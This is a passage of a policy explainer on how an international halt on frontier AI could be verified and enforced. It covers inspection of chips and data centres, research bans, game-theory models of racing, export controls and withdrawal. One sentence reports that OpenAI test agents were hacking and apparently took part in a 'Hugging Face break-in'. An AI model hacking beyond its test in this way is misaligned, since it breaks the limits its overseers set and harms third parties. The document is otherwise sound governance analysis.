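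The secure processor would have access to everything but report to inspectors only whether the chip had been used within the rules. In principle this protects secrets better than a resident inspector does, but both governments would have to believe that the processor had no hidden flaw. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique strong enough to give that confidence against a highly capable state. Security features built into the AI chips have the same weakness. Baker and colleagues think these features could eventually give the clearest view of what a chip does, but governments might have to replace chips that proved insecure.

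Cryptography could remove the need to trust the hardware. In November 2026 Anthropic and its partners released FlashProve, a prototype that proves mathematically that a particular model generated a particular reply, without revealing the model's weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing it takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU capacity as normal service, so a company could afford to prove only a sample of replies. Proving one in a thousand would add 7% to 9% to the cost. FlashProve does not cover training, and a proof about one reply does not show what else the chips were doing.

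### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Advocates of AI inspections often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors keep accounts of the nuclear material that states declare, visit the sites, install cameras, and study satellite images. They also swab surfaces for traces of uranium and plutonium. For material that a state could use directly in a bomb, the agency aims to detect within a month if enough for one weapon goes missing. An AI inspectorate with the same deadline would be too slow to stop 1,000 hidden chips from exceeding the draft's cap.

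An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres could miss undeclared ones, as nuclear inspections did in Iraq. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha research centre and found it in order. Meanwhile Iraq was working on uranium enrichment in buildings it had not declared, some of them in the same complex. The inspectors had little practical power to look elsewhere, and they uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider access. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples beyond declared sites.

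Environmental sampling helped to fix the nuclear inspection system because enriched uranium leaves particles that can last for years. Chips leave no comparable trace. They draw power and give off heat while they run, but so do all other computers, and both signs disappear once the chips are switched off. A building that housed a secret training run last year may contain no evidence of it, and the finished model could be on a drive in another country.

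Models are even harder to inspect from outside. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) points out that a model's weights and code give no such outward sign of how it will behave. A limit on compute partly avoids this problem because inspectors would need to know how much calculation took place but wouldn't need to predict what the model might do.

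Even where inspectors had something to measure, governments argued about how much access to allow. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete nuclear test ban differed mainly over the number of inspections allowed on Soviet soil each year. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number and settled for the partial ban.

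### Ready now, or in five years

Published estimates of when verification will be possible appear to conflict. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They would need to install purpose-built monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a November 2024 MIRI report, also found that most methods needed years of research, but argued that physical access could often replace those methods. AI Frontiers goes further and claims that a slowdown needs no new technology.

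The two sides agree on most of the engineering but make different assumptions about the conditions inspectors would face. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that algorithms will improve quickly, that developers will be able to train across scattered sites, and that the rules may have to cover secret military and intelligence work without exposing it. AI Frontiers assumes that frightened governments would let a rival's inspectors into their companies. If they did, inspection could begin soon. Otherwise, it would have to wait for tools that hide what inspectors do not need to see, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around those tools until much more research is done.

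Researchers have made some progress since then, but Kimpson monitored only a single chip, and Cankaya's tests and FlashProve covered only inference. Amodo, an engineering firm that hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot system to re-run recorded work. In late November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available methods still varied in maturity and needed more testing.

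The other disagreement is over whether data centres would stay open. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would then allow them to reopen. Inspectors can confirm that a large site has no power far more easily than that it is only answering customers' requests. But a shutdown would take away the AI services that both the draft treaty and the hardwired pause are meant to keep, and it would do nothing about a few hundred chips in an undeclared building.

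## Bans on AI research

A few hundred hidden chips would become more dangerous every year if researchers kept finding better ways to train AI. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to restrict research as well as hardware. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that preventing superintelligence requires stopping the work that leads to it. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills in the United States and Britain would ban superintelligent AI. Lawmakers there would also have to decide which research counts as working towards it.

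### Why limits on hardware are not enough

Progress in algorithms sometimes comes in large jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, as much as about two years of ordinary progress would. Another jump of that size could make a compute cap too high before officials had time to lower it. An approach other than deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

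A cap on compute would not stop people from looking for such methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the hardware used to develop each. Developers could still have produced half of them with eight H100s or fewer, and the draft would let anyone keep up to 16 unmonitored.

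But a simple count gives minor improvements the same weight as major ones. Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need bigger clusters to learn which are worth using. Barnett also found that the compute behind the more demanding innovations doubled each year. A hardware cap would therefore slow research without stopping it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the frontier on restricted hardware. It adds that algorithmic research is rarely monitored, partly because people worry about the effect on innovation and doubt that anyone has the capacity to do it.

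### What the draft would forbid

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research.

| Restricted research | Why the draft restricts it |
|---|---|
| Methods that make general models much more capable or much cheaper to train | Developers could build dangerous models without exceeding the compute cap |
| Training across scattered sites, or methods designed to evade the cap | Many small clusters could do the work of one large one |
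| New ways to manufacture AI chips | Chips could come from factories that nobody monitors |
| Faster or more efficient AI chip designs | A hidden cluster would need less electricity |

A Research Controls division within the Coalition Technical Body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work if their government monitored it and let the division review it. Prohibited work would be illegal, and governments could not fund, host, teach or publish it. This wording is meant to cover projects split between countries, such as one where a company in one country has an employee in another who operates chips in a third.

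MIRI explains that every member country would have a representative in the division. The division could change the categories as research developed and extend the ban beyond machine learning, for example to AI modelled on the brain.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities. The hardwired pause would need another exemption because engineers would have to design new inference chips for it, some of them more efficient than present ones.

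Article IX would require each country to make a domestic agency responsible for enforcement. The agency would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tell them where the limits were, and punish violations. It would also give people a secure way to report prohibited discoveries made by accident. American and Chinese officials would track where former AI researchers worked, place auditors in high-risk organisations, and interview researchers, with each researcher's own government allowed to observe the interview.

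Under the draft, each country sets its own penalties. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity. They also see a case for paying researchers to do other work. In 1994 the United States and other countries set up a centre that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, so they would have less reason to sell their skills. A similar programme for AI researchers would cost far more per person.

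### How inspectors would look for forbidden work

Scher, who also co-wrote the draft, lists 28 measures that could help governments enforce a research ban. He considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established companies, and academics or small groups acting on their own. Eight of the measures deal with secret projects, twelve with organisations that have declared themselves, and five with the use of known chips. The other three would limit the spread of algorithms, data and models that can do AI research.

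Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best means of finding secret projects. He would reward informants as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, which pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to an informant's family. Undercover officers could pose as recruiters for an illegal project or as customers for unregistered chips. International judges could issue search warrants, since researchers usually write down their ideas and results. Scher also includes lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable, because he thinks a weak signal might still justify a closer look.

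Under the draft, a challenge inspection would need the Executive Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block a search of its own laboratories.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to declare themselves because they have the staff and equipment to break the ban. AI software would read their code, experiment logs and research documents, and alert a human inspector only when it found a possible violation. Inspectors would need to know that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the software. Companies would also register research plans in advance and submit results before publication. At least five employees from different divisions might have to sign regular statements that no forbidden work was under way. Scher concedes that such statements would do little to stop someone determined to cheat.

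Inspectors could also review the methods used in permitted training runs. A secret group might find a better algorithm using a few hidden chips, but it would need a large cluster to make full use of the algorithm, and inspectors would be monitoring those clusters. They would then discover the earlier research when they found an unfamiliar method in the training code. This check would fail if the algorithm were efficient enough for the group to train its model on the hidden chips.

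Enforcing a research ban would greatly reduce privacy. High-risk researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their phones, on computers with monitoring software. If existing models could do forbidden research, software would also have to screen people's prompts and the models' replies. That would extend the surveillance from a few thousand specialists to everyone who used AI on a monitored cluster. Scher suggests that automated screening could protect privacy by sending only suspicious cases to a person, but warns that governments could misuse several of these measures for political repression.

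Scher gives no probability that inspectors would detect a violation, and says he is uncertain how easy verification would be. He thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem, because small clusters are difficult to find. He is more confident that the law itself would deter people. He expects effort on frontier AI research to fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the estimate speculative.

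If progress fell in proportion to effort, even the 10% figure would make a large difference:

annual gain under the ban = (annual gain before the ban)^(share of effort remaining)

A threefold annual gain in efficiency would fall to about 12% a year, and a 60-fold gain to about 50%. Both are below the roughly 60% a year at which a hardwired pause could last a decade. But progress might fall by less than research effort, because the remaining researchers would concentrate on the best ideas and could have AI systems to help them.

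### How many people could do the work

The case for monitoring researchers depends on there being few of them. Scher and colleagues make the following rough estimates.

| Group | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Those critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People attending the main AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
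| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 is roughly double the 2,708 contributors named in announcements and papers for six leading models, to allow for companies that do not publish such lists. Scher treats tens of thousands as a reasonable overall number to monitor. Governments could interview that many people regularly. *The Closing Window* adds that foreign intelligence agencies might notice if a government recruited several leading researchers for a secret project, but that researchers could also move to countries that refused to cooperate.

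These estimates apply when people do most of the research, but AI companies are trying to automate it. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, has warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but hardly any experts.

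Anyone can copy an AI researcher once its weights are available. According to *The Closing Window*, the best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A frontier model may take 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. In the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents at once, almost a quarter of the estimated technical staff of all the leading companies combined. Those agents were hacking rather than doing research, but the test shows how quickly a company can multiply its workforce.

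Scher points out that close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people, which is an advantage for inspectors. He suggests allowing chips to run only approved models and limiting computer code to 5% of the training data for new models. But testers have no reliable way to show that a model cannot do AI research, and hidden chips could run any model. The draft's headcount therefore helps identify the people most able to start a secret project, but it no longer limits how much work that project could do.

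### How well earlier restrictions held

Nuclear physicists began keeping their work secret before any government required it. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues withheld several papers, including measurements that showed graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of, as Mark and Scher (2025) recount in *Governing AI R&D*. But secrecy could also alert rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he urged Stalin to start work on a bomb.

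The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. By then the physicist Klaus Fuchs had already given the Soviet Union the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which Soviet scientists copied closely for their first test in 1949. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to secrets to design a bomb. They produced a credible design within about three years, but had no plutonium to build it with. Secrecy delayed some countries, but controls on nuclear material probably did more to limit the spread of weapons. Controls on chips could limit dangerous AI research in the same way, but only while that research needs a lot of chips.

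Biologists complied much better with a voluntary pause, though it lasted only a few months. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Berg later wrote that everyone had complied. In February 1975 scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions, while a few of the most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. The scientists expected to return to their research, and few companies had money at stake. In 1977 a California team racing to clone an insulin gene used biological material that the authorities had not yet certified. An AI research ban would begin with far more money at stake and might last for decades.

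The Soviet biological weapons programme is the worst of the three precedents. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned these weapons and then expanded its programme, partly through an organisation that appeared to do civilian medical research. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but officials blamed contaminated meat and some Western experts believed them. Outsiders learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

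The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, whereas the draft AI agreement would have interviews, auditors and protection for informants. But for more than a decade, the Soviet Union hid the true size of a biological weapons programme with about as many people as Scher would monitor. That weakens the argument that a large secret AI project would soon leak, at least in a state that controls where its scientists work and travel. Permitted research on AI applications could also provide cover for banned work, as civilian medicine did for the Soviet programme.

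### Objections to a ban

American courts might strike down part of a research ban as a violation of free speech. An order that stops publication in advance is a "prior restraint", which courts presume unconstitutional. Mark and Scher explain that the government would have to prove that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979 a judge applied this standard and stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

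The judge in that case knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence. A serious AI incident might provide some. A treaty would not solve the problem, because it cannot override constitutional rights. The draft covers experiments, papers and teaching, but the government could defend a ban on experiments more easily than a ban on the other two. If a court suspended the American ban, China would have a strong reason to stop enforcing its own.

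A ban is also difficult because nobody can reliably predict which research will make general AI more capable. The researchers who invented the transformer in 2017 were working mainly on machine translation, which the draft might have classed as a permitted application. The Research Controls division could rule on doubtful cases, and advance registration would help honest researchers avoid breaking the rules by accident. But Scher accepts that the later effects of research are hard to predict. Officials who feared another advance like the transformer would probably forbid much harmless work.

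A ban could also obstruct the safety research needed to end it. Scher and colleagues would lift the halt only after researchers had solved safety problems for years, but safety methods can also make models more useful. Training models on human preferences, for example, began partly as safety research and later helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. The draft would let safety researchers study existing models but not test their methods on more capable ones. Scher and colleagues reply that building those models before anyone knows how to control them is the danger they want to avoid. This is a fair answer if present models are similar enough to future ones for the lessons to carry over, but nobody knows whether they are.

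The draft also acknowledges that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, but it argues that an unrestricted race carries a greater risk of tyranny, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. That comparison will persuade only those who already expect superintelligence soon. The draft proposes safeguards, including narrow powers, openness and oversight by several countries, but these would be weakest where courts cannot restrain the government. Officials there could use the ban to imprison a scientist for political reasons, and the secrecy around forbidden research would make the charge hard for outsiders to check.

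## Why states would join, stay out or leave

Caps on training, chip controls, inspections and research bans would all restrict governments that are free to refuse them. Whether a government accepted them would depend largely on how dangerous it thought AI was and what it expected its rivals to do. A simple game-theory model shows how these two beliefs interact.

### A game between two states

Suppose two states each choose whether to halt or race. If only one races, it becomes dominant and gets 4 points, while the other falls behind and gets 1. If both halt, each gets 3. If both race, each gets only 2, because they spend heavily and neither pulls ahead.

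| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B halts, state A gets 4 by racing and 3 by halting. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by halting. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both halted.

That version leaves out the danger AI might pose to everyone, including the state that builds it. The expected loss, *d*, is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the points each state would lose in it. For example, a 20% chance of losing 10 points gives *d* = 2. Both states bear this expected loss if either races.

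| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 3, 3 | 1 − *d*, 4 − *d* |
| A races | 4 − *d*, 1 − *d* | 2 − *d*, 2 − *d* |

If B halts, A still gets 3 by halting but gets 4 − *d* by racing, so halting is better when *d* is more than 1. If B races, A gets 1 − *d* by halting and 2 − *d* by racing. Racing is always one point better in this case, because A suffers the loss *d* either way. The game therefore has two stable outcomes when *d* is more than 1, one in which both states halt and one in which both race.

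Shared belief in the danger makes an agreement possible, but each state still needs to trust the other or check what it is doing. If A thinks that B will halt with probability *p*, halting is A's better choice when:

*p* > 1/*d*

A will halt only if it thinks the probability that B will halt is above 50% when *d* = 2, or above 20% when *d* = 5. But a government that puts *d* below 1 will race whatever its rival does, and the rival's best reply is to race too, however frightened it is.

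Good inspections can partly replace fear as a deterrent to cheating. Suppose inspectors have a chance *q* of exposing a secret project early enough for the other state to start racing too. The cheater gets 2 − *d* if inspectors expose the project in time and 4 − *d* if they don't, so keeping the agreement is the better choice when *q* is more than (1 − *d*)/2. Even if neither state saw any danger, inspectors who exposed more than half of secret projects in time would deter cheating.

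In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) analyse a more detailed game in which one state may be ahead and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They also find that enough fear of catastrophe turns the race into a problem of trust. In their model, a state's own racing adds to the danger, so a state that is frightened enough would stop even if its rival continued. Racing is hardest to avoid when the two states are almost level. A state with a clear lead may pause while the other races to overtake it.

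Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of AI is growing, and cite polls in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. But states' choices depend on what their governments believe, in China as well as the US, and polls of Americans are weak evidence of that.

### The case for building faster

The two states are equals in the simple game, but the United States expects to win a race. If the United States valued a race at 3.5 points before counting the danger, it would prefer a mutual halt only when *d* was more than 0.5. China might value a halt at much less than 3 if the halt kept China in second place.

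The Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommends that democracies build data centres faster by speeding up permits and grid connections rather than paying subsidies. In its financial model of ten countries, speed matters more than cheap power or tax breaks. A one-year delay would cost a 100 MW American site more than $500 million, which is more than a doubling of electricity prices would cost it. The delay would also drop the United States from second to fifth place in the paper's ranking, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. The paper also recommends that democracies share safety research and standards for reporting incidents.

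If chip supply is the main limit, building data centres faster in democracies would not necessarily increase the world's total computing capacity, because chips installed in Finland cannot also be installed in the Gulf. It would slow China less than the Gulf, because China gets much of its hardware from its own factories and from smugglers.

A larger lead could also help the United States slow down. ChinaTalk quotes an estimate that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals. Chinese developers would also have less to copy if American companies slowed down, so ChinaTalk argues that the United States could regulate its companies without waiting for China. This argument doesn't extend to a complete stop, which would eventually use up any lead.

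In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economic model by Li Gan, the United States would keep its lead for 12 months if it stopped alone, twice as long as Scher and colleagues estimate. Gan reasons that a follower that relies on copying slows down as it gets closer. But Gan takes the 12-month figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model does not independently confirm it.

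Building faster to gain security could make the race worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to race if talk of a race becomes widespread. A larger buildout would also leave more chips for inspectors to monitor if governments later agreed to stop.

### Threatening to throttle China's AI

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, 2026) assumes that China will reject any deal that puts it permanently in second place. It therefore proposes that the United States be prepared to throttle China's AI industry through trade restrictions, and use that threat to win a deal in which both countries slow down.

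The game shows how such a threat could work. Suppose China values halting in second place at 1.5 points and thinks *d* is only 0.2. Racing against the United States would give it 1.8, so it would refuse to halt. If throttling reduced the value of racing by 0.5 points, to 1.3, China would do better to accept. But racing alone in secret would still give it 3.8, more than twice the value of the deal. China would still have reasons to cheat after signing, so the agreement would need strong inspections.

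The United States has leverage. Noahpinion's *America's chip export controls are working* quotes an estimate that, without exports or smuggling, America would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. In November, Washington issued an export rule that requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and caps the computing power that Chinese companies can rent, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply two-fifths of China's AI compute. The Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large Chinese technology companies, fell 13% in two weeks, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*.

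The November rule also reduces that leverage, because Washington can no longer threaten to impose those restrictions, though it could offer to lift them in a deal. The restrictions may also be easy to get around, since ChinaTalk notes that Chinese companies might rent chips in Virginia instead of Malaysia.

China can retaliate against American threats by restricting exports of rare earths. It controls about 70% of the world's supply, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, and American factories need them for fighter jets, electric cars and chips. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* recounts that Trump backed down after China retaliated in the 2025 trade war. In the truce that followed, China only postponed its new controls on critical minerals for a year and kept the older ones, SupplyChainBrain reported. Chinese leaders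 would therefore have good reason to doubt that Trump would carry out a new threat.

China's leaders might also doubt an American promise to lift restrictions. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group describes American policy as divided between making deals with China and enforcing the controls firmly, and thinks a middle path more likely than either. In November Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, eleven days after he resigned over his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a chip rental company the United States had investigated for smuggling. The board cited "input from senior levels of the United States government", and a guest on ChinaTalk's *Jensen Returns* wondered whether Trump had promised Nvidia future export licences. If companies can win exemptions this way, Beijing cannot tell how long any restriction will last.

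### What China says it wants

China's public statements support the premise that it would reject second place. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 declares that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It also opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. China presents itself as a champion of developing countries, so it might find it awkward to govern AI through a council of two countries.

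Chinese state media deny that restrictions work. A Global Times commentary in 2026 said that American containment was meant to starve China of resources but had failed in both hardware and software, according to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a blog post from September. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party, so it is unlikely to admit that the restrictions hurt. But Beijing has continued to ask for looser export controls and access to high-bandwidth memory, which suggests that the restrictions do hurt.

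But when the United States offered to sell China better chips, China's government discouraged companies from buying them. In January 2026 the United States began to consider licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, limiting them to half the volume of American sales and taking 25% of their value. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million of the chips, but their government said it would approve purchases only in exceptional cases (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). It was steering companies towards Chinese chips. Throttling might therefore frighten China's AI companies more than its government, which seems willing to accept slower progress now to depend less on the United States later.

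### Chips in return for inspection

Governments could also offer chips as a reward. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members may export nuclear material to other countries only under international safeguards. An international AI agency would set security and safety standards for advanced AI and check that countries followed them. Only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips.

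Belfield would introduce the system in four steps:

1. Manufacturers give each advanced chip an identity number and report sales to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start.
2. Each owner becomes responsible for its chips until it passes them on, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips, such as location checks or limits on networking.
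4. Exporting countries refuse to sell to countries outside the agreement.

The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the crucial parts of the chip supply chain, so the agreement could begin with those five. Belfield argues that other countries could not escape it by stockpiling chips, which go out of date within a few years. His argument holds while frontier models keep improving, as they would under his plan, which allows large training runs that meet the standards. Under a halt, old chips would remain useful for much longer, because the models their owners were trying to match would not be improving.

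Belfield acknowledges that refusing chips to some countries would encourage smuggling and research into algorithms that need less compute. In 2024, he considered smuggling a small problem. Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025, which suggests that the registry would need to work much better than the export controls did.

Countries might also resent the agreement as they have resented the NPT, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. That is why India never signed it. Belfield expects that China would probably be outside the AI agency at first because of its rivalry with the United States and fears of espionage. But he argues that his agreement would be less hostile than the export controls, since it would give China a way to regain access.

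The chips Belfield proposes offering would appeal to a country such as the United Arab Emirates, which wants to host large data centres but can't make its own hardware. They would appeal less to China, which has its own suppliers and distrusts American ones. The offer is therefore better suited to spreading an agreement than to starting one between the United States and China.

### MIRI's path from hotline to treaty

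MIRI's plan has the United States and China work up to its draft agreement in stages. They first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and each begins to track the chips on its own territory. They then open secure channels between officials, tell each other about their most powerful systems, and give notice of major training runs. After that, they negotiate limits and test inspection methods together. Finally, they sign a binding agreement and invite other states to join.

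In the game, small early steps let each government raise its estimate of *p* without risking much. If China failed to announce a training run that American intelligence had already noticed, the United States would learn something about China's honesty before it had given anything up. The two governments have agreed to set up a warning channel, which belongs to the second stage, but not to give notice of training runs. The plan's weakness is that it takes time, and MIRI itself warns that better algorithms and hardware make every year of delay harmful.

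### Countries outside the agreement

Once the two leaders had stopped, a country that stayed out could try to overtake them. It could also host research that members had banned, or hire members' scientists. Its companies could undercut competitors that had to pay for inspections, and those competitors would then lobby their governments to leave.

MIRI proposes to reward countries that join and penalise those that refuse. Members would get supervised access to shared computing clusters, and poorer ones would get technical help and money towards the cost of monitoring. Countries that refused would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Members could ban imports of AI services from those countries, impose sanctions on them and, as a last resort, use force. Researchers who moved abroad to continue forbidden work would risk arrest.

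MIRI expects the stock of chips outside the agreement to shrink as they wear out, but better algorithms could outweigh the losses. If a country lost half its chips each year while training became three times as efficient, it could still do the equivalent of 50% more training than the year before. MIRI accepts that algorithms could eventually cancel the members' advantage in compute, though it thinks a country with few chips would need many years to do this.

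Most countries would give up little by joining. The European Union has less than 5% of the world's advanced AI compute, and many smaller countries have almost none. These countries have little chance of winning the AI race but would still be harmed by a disaster. Under the draft, they could keep using existing models. The cost of monitoring could still deter small countries, so MIRI wants the United States and China to pay for most of it at first.

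Other countries would give up much more. India, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues think could become one of the best places to build data centres, would have to stop before it had caught up. The United Arab Emirates can get a site running in about 22 months, slightly faster than the United States, and would lose much of the benefit of that speed. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia are among the world's largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. If these four countries refused to join, developers could rent clusters there, at least until the chips became too old to use.

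The countries that supply the hardware have the greatest power to block an agreement. The Netherlands could refuse to restrict ASML's sales of lithography machines, and South Korea could keep selling high-bandwidth memory to outsiders. Both would lose revenue by joining and could reasonably ask for compensation. Yet neither would have a seat on the draft's Executive Council at first.

Taiwan is a harder case. Inspectors would need to enter TSMC's factories, but Beijing claims the island and would object to its signing a treaty as a state. The IAEA recognised Beijing as the government of China in 1971 but has continued to inspect Taiwan's nuclear material, and a similar arrangement could cover chips. Taiwan might still hesitate to give China any say over the industry that gives other countries a reason to defend the island.

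### Withdrawal and breakout

Under the draft, a country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that year it would have to help the other members make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence, including by neutralising its large clusters. The NPT requires only three months' notice and does not make a departing country give up its equipment.

North Korea's departure from the NPT shows how little a notice period may be worth. In 1993 it gave the required three months' notice, then suspended its withdrawal a day before the period ended. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed it had only one more day to wait. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. MIRI cites the sanctions that followed as an example of how countries can punish a holdout, but North Korea still has its weapons.

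A country leaving an AI agreement could move much faster if it kept its chips. The largest known training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, Alibaba's Zhangbei site, with about 130,000 H100-equivalents, could do that much computation in about 16 weeks, and Colossus 2 could do it in about 10 days if all its chips worked on one model. The departing country would also need researchers and data, and it would want to go beyond the models of 2025, but it could still do a great deal of training in a year.

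The withdrawal clause works only if a country surrenders its clusters before it leaves, and a government that planned to race would have no reason to do that. It could break out by expelling the inspectors and starting to train the same day. If the country were the United States or China, it might also use its veto on the Executive Council to obstruct the others during the notice period. If a hardwired pause had already been completed, however, the country would have few chips to train on.

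Breakout also becomes easier as chips accumulate. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that compute doubles every six months during a pause. A follower that needed 12 months to reach the frozen frontier at the start would need less than six after two years. In Gan's example, cooperation stops being worthwhile for both countries when that time falls below about seven months, which happens in month 19. If both countries also commit to safety research that each can verify, that point moves to about month 25. Both dates come from an illustrative scenario, but they fall well before the end of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's "Plan A".

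Gan also finds that cooperation is harder between equals. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that near-equality encourages racing. This is a problem for any deal with China, because equality might persuade Beijing to sign but would also make a breakout harder to answer in time.

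A country that left would still face Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence. That threat might persuade some governments to stay. But a government determined to leave would have a reason to prepare in secret and give no notice, since a year's notice would give the other members a year to prepare an attack.

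## Military force as a means of enforcing an agreement

The idea of attacking data centres to enforce a halt reached a wide audience in March 2023, when TIME published Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was responding to an open letter that asked developers to pause for six months, which he thought far too little. He wanted governments to shut down every large training cluster, track all AI chips sold and cap the compute anyone could use for training, with no exception for militaries. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

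Yudkowsky also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should say openly that they would run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported this as a call to threaten countries with nuclear attack. He replied that he meant the risk of nuclear retaliation by the other country. He supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first, and said that a conventional missile could destroy a data centre. His reading fits the text, though a government that took his advice would still accept some risk of nuclear war.

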